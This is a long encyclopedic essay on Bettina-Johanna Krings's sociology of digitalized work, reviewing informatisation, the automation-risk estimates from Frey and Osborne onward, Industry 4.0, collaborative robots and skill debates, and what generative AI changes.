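# Bettina-Johanna Krings on digitalization, automation and AI's effects on work

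## Krings's account of how digital technology changes work

Bettina-Johanna Krings is a German sociologist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) who studies how technology changes paid work. She mainly argues that digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), continues a practice much older than the computer, in which firms turn what workers do and know into formal information and use it to plan, automate and control the work. In her view, the effects on workers depend mostly on how employers and governments organise this process. She therefore disagrees with forecasters who expect machines to eliminate a large share of jobs, and with the promoters of Industry 4.0. Industry 4.0 is the German industrial policy vision of factories in which data link machines, products and people, and production largely organises itself.

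### Career and main works

According to Knowledge Society's profile *Bettina Johanna Krings*, Krings completed a master's degree in political science, sociology and anthropology at Heidelberg in 1994 and a doctorate at Frankfurt in 2015, with a thesis on individualisation as a life strategy. EconBiz's undated author profile, *Bettina-Johanna Krings*, lists her as working at KIT's Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) since 1995 and heading its research area on knowledge society and knowledge policy. That title may be out of date, since in February 2026 KIT listed her under the coordination of its Liberal Arts and Sciences programme, with an office at ITAS.

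According to ITAS's *Work and technology*, Krings has led the institute's research on work since 2009, together with Linda Nierling, António Moniz and Philipp Frey. She also leads the ITAS part of KARL, a federally funded project on AI in workplaces in the Karlsruhe region. ITAS's *Artificial Intelligence for Working and Learning in the Karlsruhe Region (KARL)* gives the project's dates as 2021 to 2026.

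Technology assessment studies the social consequences of a technology to inform public decisions about it. According to *Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis*, a profile of ITAS on the website of its partner 3DMM2O, the institute's researchers look for systemic and unintended effects and offer decision-makers options for policy and design. In *Business as Usual?* (2007), Krings argued that the field should also examine the changing social conditions under which people develop technology. Her work on employment takes this broader approach, covering management and labour law at least as much as machines.

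Her main texts on work, some of them co-authored, are these:

- *Wandel der Arbeit* (2007), an introduction to a set of articles on the changing nature of work
- *Die Ökonomisierung der gesellschaftlichen Arbeit* (2016), whose title means "the economisation of society's work"
- *Robots working with humans or humans working with robots?* (2016), with Moniz
- *Informatisiert, vernetzt & effizient?* (2017), conference slides with Moniz and Nierling
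- *Digitalisiert, effizient & global?* (2018), a book chapter on the continuing spread of technology through paid work
- *Arbeit und Technik* (2021), a chapter in a handbook on the ethics of technology
- *IT Freelancers as Knowledge Workers* (2023), with Nierling and a third author, L. Küstermann
- *Human-centered approaches in working environments needs ethical reflection* (2024), with Frey, on experiences from KARL
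- *Digitalisierung der Arbeit und die (neue) Qualität gesundheitlicher Belastungen in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a preprint of August 2026 on digital work and health

The 2018 chapter and the 2026 preprint state the theory most fully. Krings builds both largely from other people's concepts and fieldwork, so it matters who made each finding.

### Informatisation, from the ledger to the office

Informatisation (*Informatisierung*) means turning work processes and workers' experience into formal information that someone can calculate, plan and control. Digitalization is its current form. Krings takes the idea mainly from the industrial sociologist Rudi Schmiede. In her retelling, it starts with experiential knowledge, which workers gain from practice and cannot fully write down as rules. Suppose a machine operator can hear when a tool is wearing out. To use that knowledge without the operator,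 the firm has to isolate it from its surroundings. It loses the sense of time, mental images, feelings and values that went with it, and becomes a quantity, say a vibration reading and a threshold, that a clerk or a machine can calculate with. Schmiede links the result to Karl Marx's "abstract labour", which Krings glosses as deskilled and exchangeable work. Once a task is described without reference to the person who does it, the firm can give it to somebody else.

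Firms built up a layer of descriptions of their operations by recording how many pieces a shop produced, how long each task took and how often production broke down. Managers needed these figures to steer operations that had become too complex to oversee by eye. Krings stresses that this layer acquired a logic of its own, because managers can rearrange numbers in ways they cannot rearrange goods.

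Taylorism, the method of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, applied the same thinking to the worker's movements. Managers split a job into the smallest time units they could, removed the unnecessary ones and fitted the rest more closely to the purpose. Krings, relying on a handbook article by R. Schmidt, points out that this breakdown let firms give some steps to machines and set standard times for the steps people still did. Firms tied pay to those times, so workers had a reason to go as fast as they could. Krings treats automation and control as a pair because an employer needs the same formal description of a task to mechanise it as to time the person doing it.

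For most of the twentieth century, sociologists associated this split between planning and execution with factories. Krings argues in the 2018 chapter that it has since spread to services and knowledge work. She draws her explanation from the economist Luc Soete, who argues that information technology stores, processes and transmits information at minimal cost, merges computing with communication, and works across borders from the start. A firm can therefore take copy-editing, software development or data analysis out of its normal workflow, digitise it and send it to a site in another country. The labour researcher Ursula Huws had described how businesses break down into branches and then into single operations, with more value added the more specialised and automatable each operation is. Krings sees this as Taylor's logic applied with different technology. She considers the kind of work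 affected to be new, since a few decades earlier hardly anyone thought that qualified, knowledge-based jobs could be divided in this way.

She had made a related point in 2007, looking back at the German sociology congress held in Bamberg in 1982 under the title "Crisis of the work society?". A "work society", as Olaf Struck explains the congress's use of the term, is one in which most people depend directly or indirectly on paid work for their share in material and social life, and in which norms and values centre on work and achievement. Participants in Bamberg still ruled out standardising knowledge-based work. Krings replied that employers had found another way to control and increase the use of labour, through self-organisation and flexibility. This complicates the view that office work simply extends Taylor's methods, because employers here exert control by holding workers responsible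 for results while giving them more discretion over the details. It also shows why she thinks the subject matters outside the workplace. If income, standing and shared norms all depend on paid work, then changing how firms define good work also changes much of the rest of people's lives.

For these reasons, Krings refuses to call digitalization a revolution. The World Wide Web, which she dates to 1990, transformed how people search for and process information, but in the preprint she denies that it was a disruptive break. She describes digitalization as the "culmination point" of a transformation that began with the informatisation of industrial work.

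### What happens when care becomes data

Krings's most detailed example is nursing. In her account, before a hospital can manage care digitally, somebody has to redescribe it as a series of formal procedures, so that a nurse's work with a patient becomes a set of entries. From the early 1990s, German health reforms added new financing rules and a billing system based on these entries, which let providers charge for single steps of work. Hospitals also used the formal descriptions for care records, quality standards and workflow planning. Krings calls the resulting sector a "health market", a term she takes from a book edited by Alexandra Manzei and Schmiede.

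She then quotes a nurse cited in a 2022 study by Margit Weihrich and Marc Jungtäubl. The nurse says that when a new patient arrives on the ward, the first thing to do is "computer work with him. And nothing human."

A nurse meeting a patient would ordinarily look, ask, perhaps touch, and then judge what the patient needs. Now the first contact follows the fields on a screen. The nurse still has the professional skill, but the job begins with a different task, and the system records only the care it has a field for. Sitting with a frightened patient for ten minutes may be the best nursing of the day and not appear in the record. Krings concludes that informatisation changes how professionals gain access to the core of their own work. She adds that where formal procedure overrides the timing and judgement of professional practice, the friction can lead to exhaustion, frustration and alienation.

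Weihrich and Jungtäubl themselves describe several conflicts in nursing, including those between formal processes and practical necessities and between economic and professional criteria. They also call digitalization "Janus-faced" in their title, which suggests a more mixed picture than the quotation alone. One nurse's remark is good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is. It also doesn't show whether the computer or the billing rules cause the problem. A hospital that charged by the step could make the nurse begin by entering the same information on a paper form.

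Krings would probably accept that last point. In a footnote she writes that informatisation and economisation depend on each other, because nobody can apply economic measures to work without first identifying, formalising and timing its steps. So the example supports her claim about formal records better than it supports any claim about digital technology itself.

### Why she does not blame the technology

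In both main texts, Krings rejects technological determinism, the view that a technology by itself determines its social results. In the 2018 chapter she notes, citing the sociologist Jörg Flecker, that workplace equipment and the institutional conditions of work had clearly worsened in many sectors as employment shifted towards services. She attributes this to changes inside organisations and firms and to labour-market policy, not to the technology.

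In the preprint, Krings describes how governments deregulated their economies from the 1980s onwards. In Germany, temporary agency work and the low-wage sector grew, followed later by platform work and self-employment without protection under labour law. Krings holds that deregulation created the setting in which firms digitalized work, and that digital technology in turn furthered deregulation. In public services, employers introduced information technology during the same years in which they privatised services and cut staff in the name of "lean management" and "new public management". The studies she reviews in 2018 could hardly separate the effects of the technology from those of the reorganisation. Anyone who compares such a workplace before and after a new system and attributes the whole difference to the software will therefore get the cause wrong. ITAS takes the same position for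 its research group, stating that a causal model running from technical innovation to the structure of work can hardly describe these changes any more.

But she thinks technology also has effects of its own. Digital systems need formalised input, and she writes that providing it usually involves far-reaching intervention in organisations, professions and workplace cultures. She observes that industrial firms tend to fit the work to the technical specifications and discover the effects on occupations afterwards. At one point in the preprint she calls the spread of digital technology through all areas of work unstoppable, which is in tension with her closing argument that its effects on health are a matter of social choice.

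The two can be reconciled. On the most sensible reading, the technology requires some formal description of the work, while employers, insurers and legislators decide which steps go into it, in how much detail, and what follows for pay and staffing. This position is reasonable and fits the nursing case. The best evidence for it would be a comparison of the same system in two differently organised workplaces, with better results in one of them, but Krings offers no such comparison in either text. She gives a strong reason to doubt simple causal accounts of technology and offers a plausible alternative, but her evidence does not really test that alternative.

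### Is AI just the latest high point?

The preprint's section on informatisation covers AI in one sentence and a footnote. Krings calls AI the logical continuation of the general use of digital technology, and says it has brought the informatisation of work in Germany, and thereby its automation and control, to "a further high point". The footnote refers to the philosopher Gabriele Gramelsberger, who doesn't discuss work but describes the digital as the abstraction of human abilities into formats that suit machines.

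In 2017 Krings and colleagues described the personal computer and the internet as high points that succeeded double-entry bookkeeping, while in 2026 the World Wide Web is one of the first high points. The starting date also varies. The 2018 chapter opens with a quotation from Fritz Böhle and colleagues that traces the numerical recording of production back to antiquity, but its main text dates the start of the process to the last century. The preprint dates it to the beginnings of industry. This variation is the most serious objection to her account, because if a theory fits the ledger, the stopwatch, the PC and the language model equally well, it may be of little help in predicting what any one of them will do.

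Her texts contain a partial answer. The process may be old, but it has spread from factory tasks to services and then to the knowledge work that the Bamberg sociologists thought exempt. The theory also leads to a testable prediction that a task's exposure to automation depends more on how far someone can formalise it than on the skill or status of the job. Krings cites an example from the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer: simple assembly work has proved harder to automate than complex calculations in administration.

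AI challenges this prediction. In Schmiede's sequence, people formalise a task before a machine does it. A system that learns from examples can skip some of this formalising, since nobody has to write down the rules for summarising a conversation or drafting a letter before a language model does it. Krings does not discuss this difference. A defender could say that the examples are themselves records from decades of digital work, and that employers still choose what to measure and which workers to hold to those measures. I think that argument preserves the continuity she cares about.

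 It also concedes that the old limit on automation, the experience nobody could write down, has moved.

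## Will automation and AI eliminate jobs or change them?

The best-known estimate of how much human work machines could take over comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They concluded that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Their estimate started a long debate in Germany and elsewhere. Krings joined it with Moniz and Philipp Frey, her KIT colleague, who is not related to the Oxford economist. In *Technology as enabler of the automation of work* (2021), they accept that machines could do far more of today's work, but deny that anyone can infer an unemployment rate from that.

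### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Economists had mostly assumed that computers take over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive at the rest. Frey and Osborne argued that this no longer held, because machine learning programs could find patterns in large amounts of data, which made it possible to automate non-routine work such as driving and legal research. They expected three kinds of task to remain hard to automate, and called these engineering bottlenecks. The first was perception and manipulation, such as recognising and picking up odd-shaped objects in a cluttered home. The others were creative intelligence, the ability to come up with new and valuable ideas, and social intelligence, which people need to negotiate, persuade or care for someone.

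They expressed the idea in a small economic model. Output is

Q = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β, with β between 0 and 1,

where S is labour on tasks that computers can do, C is computer capital and N is labour on the bottleneck tasks. Because the formula adds S and C, a unit of computing does exactly what a unit of susceptible labour does, and firms buy computing instead of hiring as it gets cheaper. N multiplies the result, so extra computing makes people on bottleneck tasks more productive. The model therefore contains both a loss and a gain for workers. The 47% covers only the loss, since the authors limited their estimate to substitution within the mix of jobs that existed in 2010.

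For the estimate they used O*NET, a US Labor Department database of what each occupation requires, which gave them 702 occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers they labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and otherwise a 0. They then took nine O*NET ratings to stand for the bottlenecks:

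- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others

A statistical classifier estimated how the ratings related to the 70 labels and used this relationship to assign each of the 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk and employed 47% of workers. Another 19% worked in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% in occupations below 30%. The high-risk group included most transport and logistics workers, most office support staff and, more surprisingly, many service and sales workers, such as cashiers and telemarketers. It also included paralegals, but not lawyers. On average, occupations with a higher probability of automation had lower pay and education levels.

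Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by fitting it to half of the labelled occupations and predicting the other half, repeating this 100 times. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the hand labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right. Frey and Osborne write that one can judge that only once an occupation has actually been computerised. In *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, a report for the German labour ministry, Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn (2015) therefore interpreted the classifier's result for each occupation as the probability that the experts would call it automatable.

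### Counting jobs instead of occupations

Other researchers soon applied the American scores to Germany. Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk, in ING-DiBa's *Die Roboter kommen* (2015), counted 18.3 million of 30.9 million German jobs, or 59%, as threatened in their present form. Bonin and colleagues estimated 42%. Both teams assumed that a German occupation is as automatable as its American counterpart, so their estimates differ more because of how they matched occupations and which workers they counted than because they disagreed about what machines can do.

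The main objection to all three figures is that people in the same occupation do different things. In an invented example, 40 of 100 clerks mostly enter data, and their jobs score 90% for automatability. The other 60 also deal with customers and sort out disputes, and their jobs score 60%. The average is 72%. With a 70% threshold, a researcher who scores the occupation puts all 100 clerks at high risk, while one who scores each person's job puts 40 there, even though the clerks and the technology are the same. With a 75% threshold, the first count would drop to zero and the second would stay at 40, so scoring whole occupations can understate risk as well as exaggerate it.

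Bonin and colleagues also did the person-based count, using PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills in which workers report what they do at work, to estimate how the automation scores varied with those tasks. By this method, 12% of German jobs and 9% of American jobs were at high risk. They attribute the difference to the greater share of American workers who teach, give presentations or plan other people's work. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn extended the task-based approach to 21 countries and found an average of 9%, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria.

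| Source | Country | What it scored | Share at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | US | Occupations | 47% |
| ING-DiBa | Germany | Occupations | 59% |
| Bonin and colleagues | Germany | Occupations | 42% |
| Bonin and colleagues | Germany | Individual jobs, by task | 12% |
| Bonin and colleagues | US | Individual jobs, by task | 9% |
| Arntz and colleagues | 21 OECD countries | Individual jobs, by task | 9% |

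Krings and colleagues cite the 9% figure for the US and the OECD average as the more cautious estimate. They cite only the 42% figure from the German report, although its 12% figure would have supported their argument better.

Some of the drop from 47% to 9% may come from the statistical method. Bonin and colleagues found no clear relationship between the automation scores and the tasks workers described. They take this as evidence that people in occupations considered likely to be automated also do work that is hard to automate, which is plausible. But a statistical model with poor predictors tends to give everybody a score near the average, so few people cross a 70% threshold, whatever their jobs are like. The two 9% figures for the US are also not independent, since Gregory and Zierahn worked on both studies.

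Krings and her co-authors also blur the difference between tasks and jobs. They write that scientists agree on a great potential for automation, with almost one in two tasks becoming replaceable in the next one or two decades. But Frey and Osborne's 47% is a share of employment, not of tasks, and estimates in the literature ranged from 9% to 59%, so researchers had not reached agreement. The best support for the claim is a McKinsey Global Institute study they cite, which estimated that existing technology could automate 45% to 47% of work activities. That estimate and the 9% could both be true. If machines could do half of the tasks in every job, half of all tasks would be replaceable, but no job would be mostly replaceable. This would have been a better argument for their position than a claim of consensus, because it shows how a large technical potential could change nearly every job and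 eliminate few.

### From technical potential to lost jobs

The 2021 paper centres on the distinction between studies that estimate substitution potential, the share of jobs or tasks that technology could take over, and studies that try to predict how many jobs will disappear. Krings and colleagues point out that "every second worker could be substituted" means "half the workforce will be unemployed" only if no new jobs appear, which they consider highly improbable.

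Frey and Osborne had made the same distinction. They "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they list wages, regulation, political resistance and changes within occupations among the factors they left out. Krings and her co-authors acknowledge most of this. Their criticism applies mainly to how others used the number, though Frey and Osborne contributed to the confusion by calling these "jobs at risk" and expecting computers to replace many of them relatively soon.

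Whether a machine that could do a job replaces the worker depends on several things, the most basic of which is cost. A firm has little reason to automate if the equipment costs far more than the wages it saves, and in 2013 an industrial robot with machine vision and precise movement typically cost $100,000 to $150,000. Frey and Osborne expected wages to rise relative to the price of machines in the long run, so they thought cost affected when jobs would be automated more than whether they would be. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whom Krings and colleagues cite, add that wages influence what happens after a firm automates. Automation raises productivity a lot and tends to increase the demand for labour where wages are high and workers scarce, but where wages are low, the firm gains little and may need fewer people.

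Law and politics may also slow the replacement of workers. Krings and her co-authors expect safety rules and other regulation to slow it more than protest will, though they also mention unions and militant workers. Bonin and colleagues cite self-driving cars, where it was unclear who would be liable for a crash. Frey and Osborne mention that the British government dropped a £12.7 billion plan for electronic patient records in 2011 after doctors resisted it.

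Adoption can be slow even when nobody objects. Engineers tend to overestimate how soon a technology will work in practice, and firms may not find people who can run it. Krings and colleagues blame this shortage partly on training systems and partly on profit-oriented management, although they think German vocational training usually responds quickly to new demands.

Automation can also change a job without leading to a dismissal. Bonin and colleagues cite studies of earlier computerisation in which much of the adjustment took place within existing jobs, as employees handed over the automatable tasks and spent more time on the others. For example, a bank clerk who no longer counts cash may spend the time advising customers.

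The last factor is new demand. If automation makes goods cheaper or firms more profitable, people may buy more and firms may hire again. Krings and her co-authors accept this but doubt that the planet could sustain the extra consumption. In his KIT dissertation, *Towards an Automated (Anti-)Utopia*, Philipp Frey (2024) criticises the German debate for relying on a "fair-weather scenario" of much greater international competitiveness and strong growth. This is a good objection to the more optimistic forecasts, because countries can't all win export markets from one another, and some of the jobs gained in Germany would be lost elsewhere.

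Evidence from German firms before generative AI fits the distinction between automation potential and actual job loss. According to New Business (2018), an Austrian trade magazine, the ZEW research institute estimated that machines had replaced 5% of employees in Germany within five years, but that the greater use of machines had increased the total number of jobs by 1%. The estimate relied on information from companies and covers a short period of economic growth, but it is still hard to reconcile with reading the 47% as a forecast.

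### The losses Krings does expect

Many workers can face disruption even when the total number of jobs is stable. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2015), a research foundation linked to the German trade unions, reported a scenario in which German industry would lose 490,000 jobs by 2025 and gain 430,000, a net loss of only 60,000. But the lost jobs involve routine work and the new ones require higher qualifications, so many of the people who lose their jobs could not simply move into the new ones.

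In 2018, Krings wrote that most German scenarios foresaw no massive job cuts but a growing demand for skilled workers at the expense of people in routine jobs. In the 2026 preprint, she is more pessimistic about low-skilled production and logistics work, where she expects heavy job losses because firms can turn well-structured, rule-based tasks into algorithms. She takes this point from the sociologist Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen.

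Krings agrees with the forecasters about who is most exposed, but not about the total. Frey and Osborne also put production and logistics in their first wave, and Bonin and colleagues found the same pattern in Germany. The average automation probability there was 80% for workers with only primary education and 18% for those with a doctorate, and 61% for the lowest-paid tenth and 20% for the highest-paid. But her forecast needs more support than she gives it. It appears in a footnote, without a number or a date, and its source is from 2017. It is also hard to reconcile with her example from Pfeiffer, in which simple assembly work proved harder to automate than complex office calculations.

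### What AI since 2023 changes

AI has largely overcome the bottlenecks to automating cognitive work that Frey and Osborne identified in 2013. They considered mathematicians safe because mathematicians develop new principles, and observed that even text-only conversation was difficult for computers. AI systems now prove new theorems, write software and hold long conversations on almost any subject. Progress in perception and manipulation has been slower, and robots still have difficulty working in a cluttered kitchen.

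The estimates from 2013 to 2016 are therefore out of date, the low ones no less than the high one, because they all depend on the same 70 labels. The 9% and 12% estimates are low because many workers spend part of their day exchanging information, negotiating or advising, which the researchers treated as hard to automate. Language models can now do a good deal of this. The finding that automation risk falls with education is doubtful for the same reason, since a degree protected people in these models mainly by leading to creative and social tasks.

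Early studies of employment since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 have had mixed results. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a general slump at technology companies does not easily explain the result. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them.

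In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that large language models had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects larger than about 1%, and users reported saving only about 3% of their working time.

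Both results can be true. An average over all workers will barely change if firms keep their staff but hire fewer beginners, and Danish employers may also have behaved differently from American ones. Krings's approach would predict such differences. But a firm that stops hiring juniors is eliminating jobs, even if it dismisses nobody, and this seems to have begun in some occupations by 2025, according to the American data. Neither study covers the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out whole projects that earlier chatbots could only help with, so the small Danish effects are weak evidence about what comes next.

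Krings's distinction between the potential for automation and actual job loss still holds, because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. Liability or law may still prevent a hospital or a court from replacing a professional with a system that could do the work. The other barriers have weakened to different degrees. Cost and slow adoption mattered most for robots, which a firm has to buy, install and fence off. An office that already works on computers can start using a language model in an afternoon, for a small fraction of a salary. Her own theory of informatisation counts against the reassuring forecasts here, because decades of turning office work into data have left it ready for AI to take over.

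The argument most closely tied to older machines is that employees will move on to tasks that are harder to automate. This worked while machines calculated and people advised, but it works less well when the same system can do both. New demand also creates fewer jobs if AI can meet it. Krings and colleagues saw part of the problem in 2021, when they warned that the service sectors that had once absorbed workers from manufacturing were now open to automation themselves, and that many countries had cut back the welfare states that would have to help those workers. These warnings have held up better than their suggestion that employment could stay roughly the same because technology had not reduced it in the past.

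## Industry 4.0, robots and the skills of workers

In April 2013, a few months before Frey and Osborne published their estimate, a working group of German companies and research institutes issued a much more hopeful forecast. In *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0*, Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig (2013) described factories that would largely organise themselves and give people more interesting work. Krings quotes them repeatedly in her 2018 chapter but does not share their optimism.

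### What Industry 4.0 promised

The authors attributed the first three industrial revolutions to mechanisation, electricity and information technology, and expected the fourth to come from linking everything in a factory through the internet. Machines, warehouses and conveyor systems would exchange data and control one another without waiting for a central planner. Each product would carry a record of its production so far and the steps still to come. If a customer changed the order for a half-finished pump, the machines would read the pump's record and rearrange their schedule. Firms could then make even single items at a profit, and the authors also expected fewer disruptions.

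Workers would also benefit, because assistance systems, such as a tablet that displays the right instructions at the right moment, would take over routine tasks and free them for "creative, value-added activities". They would make more of their own decisions and combine work more easily with private life. The authors also considered Germany's ageing workforce, since the average age at many manufacturers was already in the mid-forties. They cited research suggesting that productivity depends on time in the job, how work is organised and the working environment, rather than age. Better-designed jobs would therefore let people work productively until later in life.

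Kagermann and colleagues, whose writing team included Constanze Kurz of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, warn in their chapter on work that employees may lose control, feel alienated and overwork themselves. They add that a company can use the same system to dictate every detail of a job or to give employees information for their own decisions, and that the scientists and managers who set it up determine which it will be. This is very close to Krings's own view. The weakness is in the presentation, because they first say the benefits will happen and only afterwards make them depend on training, participation and a different style of management.

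### The gap between expectations and effects

In the 2018 chapter, Krings argues that describing digital technology as a success story hides a gap between what people expect of it and what it does at work. Hardly anyone had studied how deeply the new systems affect industrial jobs. Industrial sociologists had paid little attention to technology for years, and conditions differed so much between workplaces that nobody could generalise from the technology alone. This is a good reason to distrust confident promises about the technology, though it doesn't show they were false.

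As in her general account, Krings objects that engineers define the system first and firms then adapt the work to it. The engineers' visions also contrast starkly with the history of industrial workplaces, where many people still do physically and mentally exhausting work. Her third reason comes from the sociologist Fritz Böhle, who argues that larger and more closely networked systems become more prone to faults, which contradicts the promise of fewer disruptions. When a stand-alone machine stops, one step of production stops, whereas a wrong sensor reading in a network can disrupt every machine that relies on it.

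Case studies from German companies give some support to both sides. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2018), in *Arbeit 4.0*, draws on visits to 33 companies, mostly small and medium-sized, and interviews with managers and works councils. At a small metal firm, production workers used to phone a logistics worker for parts, but he was sometimes on his break or forgot the order. They now order by tablet, and he sees the requests in sequence on a smartwatch. He and the production workers welcome the change because it has reduced stress and disruptions. At an equipment maker, engineers used a simulation to design a process for shaping sheet metal, but the metal kept tearing. The technicians could not explain why until they called in an experienced colleague, who found that the tool curved too sharply. The cases don't measure how often faults occur, but they suggest that digital systems can remove everyday problems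 and still leave firms dependent on experienced people when something unusual goes wrong.

The gap was widest in the speed of change. Hirsch-Kreinsen cites a 2016 survey in which 46.5% of German production firms had not yet considered using the new digital technologies. Most companies in his own sample extended their existing systems and left jobs much as they were, because bigger changes to equipment and staff would have been expensive and risky. This supports Krings's doubts about the success story, but it counts just as much against forecasts of rapid harm.

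### Working beside a robot

Industrial robots traditionally worked behind fences. Newer collaborative robots share a workspace with people, and engineers have mostly treated this as a problem of safety and ergonomics. In *Robots Working with Humans or Humans Working with Robots?*, Moniz and Krings (2016) argue that this view of the technology's social side is too narrow.

They begin with task complexity. A worker might, for example, fit parts into a casing while a robot arm holds it. Besides the assembly, she has to anticipate the arm's next movement, keep out of its way, watch a screen and decide whether to intervene if something looks wrong. This adds to her mental workload, the demand on her attention and judgement, even if the robot has made the job physically lighter.

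People need situation awareness, an up-to-date sense of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. More information doesn't necessarily help, because people faced with many displays and signals may concentrate on the simpler ones and miss the one that matters. Moniz and Krings cite a review by Prewett and colleagues, which found that people perform better in visually simple environments and that sound and touch signals help as the task gets harder.

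Developers hope to reduce the load with "intuitive" interfaces, which people can operate by using what they already know without thinking about it. For example, a worker might guide the robot's arm through a movement by hand instead of writing a program. That could let an experienced machinist set up the robot herself and give her more say over production. But it could also let the firm replace her with someone who needs less training, or make the robot independent enough to work without either of them. Moniz and Krings don't say which is more likely, and write that the link between intuitive design and workers' qualifications is still largely unknown.

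The best argument for the authors' wider view is that a robot can be safe and comfortable to work with while its operator does nothing but press buttons. Judging the quality of the job also requires asking who makes decisions, who is responsible for mistakes, and whether workers can use and extend their skills. The authors recommend job rotation, more varied tasks and work groups that largely manage themselves, and they criticise system developers for delivering technical solutions without organisational ones.

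Their evidence is thin for the questions they ask. They rely mainly on published research, together with interviews from projects at KIT and a European research programme. The interviewees were robotics researchers, managers, safety experts, developers, engineers and members of workers' committees. They do not say how many people they interviewed. The list includes no robot operators as such, which is awkward for an article that criticises robot makers for neglecting the operator's perspective.

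Moniz and Krings (2016) report in *Special Issue on Robots and the Work Environment* that Astrid Weiss and colleagues tested a prototype robot in three industrial cases. The team found that the robot had to adapt its pace to the operators to avoid disrupting their routines, and that extra layers between user, robot and workplace lowered productivity. Workers often said they feared that an improved version would replace them.

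### Do the machines raise or lower skills?

Sociologists have argued for decades about whether automation reduces workers' skills. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is the classic statement of deskilling, the view that managers use machinery to take knowledge and discretion away from workers. Ten years later, Horst Kern and Michael Schumann made the opposite case for parts of German industry. They argued that a firm with complex automated equipment needs people who can understand it and keep it running, so it may have good reason to widen skilled jobs instead of splitting them up. Krings values their work because it turned attention from the number of jobs lost to how firms use human ability, and because they wanted workers to help shape the technology.

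A third possibility is polarisation, in which jobs grow at the top and bottom of the skill range and shrink in the middle. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Industry 4.0*, found signs of this in about 23 company case studies from 2014 to 2019, most clearly in logistics. Logistics firms created skilled jobs supervising the new systems and kept simple packing and assembly jobs because labour cost less than the machines. He still sees good reasons to expect upgrading overall. However, much of the support for that comes from managers' predictions, and managers who have just invested in a system have reason to think well of it.

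Two of his earlier cases show that the same kind of technology can either give workers more say over their work or reduce it. One metal supplier introduced software that continually adjusts the production schedule. Firms usually keep such scheduling in an office, but the head of this company gave part of it to the shop floor, reasoning that skilled workers know their machines best and had only lacked the data. A logistics company put computers on its forklifts that display the next five to ten orders. Drivers can still change the sequence, but the company could later require them to follow it.

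At the supplier in the first case, the workers who gained were experienced and well qualified, and had long rearranged jobs informally to save set-up time. Their semi-skilled colleagues only helped to set up the machines. Moniz and Krings also write more generally that highly qualified workers have better chances with robots, while less skilled ones tend to end up in repetitive jobs. So "upgrading" and "polarisation" can both accurately describe the same factory, depending on whose job one looks at.

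Some evidence supports the confidence that Krings and colleagues place in German vocational training. In *The 'Future of Employment' on the Shop Floor*, Pfeiffer found that non-routine work matters even in production, especially for people with vocational training in machine-related occupations, and that shop-floor employees cope with change better than many assume. At one of the more advanced firms Hirsch-Kreinsen studied, the works council saw no greater need for new kinds of training after the company automated its internal logistics, but this may only be because the jobs hardly changed. A good apprenticeship system also does little for semi-skilled workers who never went through it, and polarisation threatens them most.

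### Assembly and office work in the age of AI

Krings takes from Sabine Pfeiffer the claim that simple assembly is harder to automate than complex administrative calculation, which runs against the usual ranking of skills. Pfeiffer based this claim on 62 interviews in five assembly plants (*Robots, Industry 4.0 and Humans*, 2016). Assembly workers constantly use experiential knowledge to deal with small irregularities, so their work is less routine than it looks from outside. Administrative calculation may be difficult for a person, but it is easier to automate because its inputs are already numbers and its rules are explicit.

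In Hirsch-Kreinsen's study, for example, a chair manufacturer tried several times to replace its seamstresses with robots and failed. According to the managing director, the women worked more flexibly, wasted less fabric and could feel fine differences between materials. They were semi-skilled, so a forecaster who looked only at formal qualifications would have expected them to be among the first to be replaced.

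The part of the claim about offices is stronger now, because language models can do much more of the work there than calculation. The part about assembly is less certain. Pfeiffer's interviews and Hirsch-Kreinsen's cases all date from before generative AI, and show what firms could not automate with the robots of the time. If a robot can learn the seamstress's skill from many demonstrations, the obstacles become collecting those examples and building a good enough hand.

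In factories, AI can now help plan production, write control programs and diagnose faults, the tasks that were supposed to make workers' jobs more demanding, while people still have to fit awkward cables. This also conflicts with what Kagermann and colleagues expected in 2013, that machines would take the routine tasks and leave people the creative ones. Skilled workers may use AI to do more of the planning themselves, as at the metal supplier. But a firm can now automate the interesting part of the job first, and workers can rely less on Kern and Schumann's argument if the firm needs fewer people who understand the equipment.

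### Involving workers in design

Krings proposes involving workers while engineers are still developing the technology. She wants firms to build on the German debates of the 1970s about making work more humane, including their ideas on teamwork and co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*), the legal right of works councils to take part in certain company decisions.

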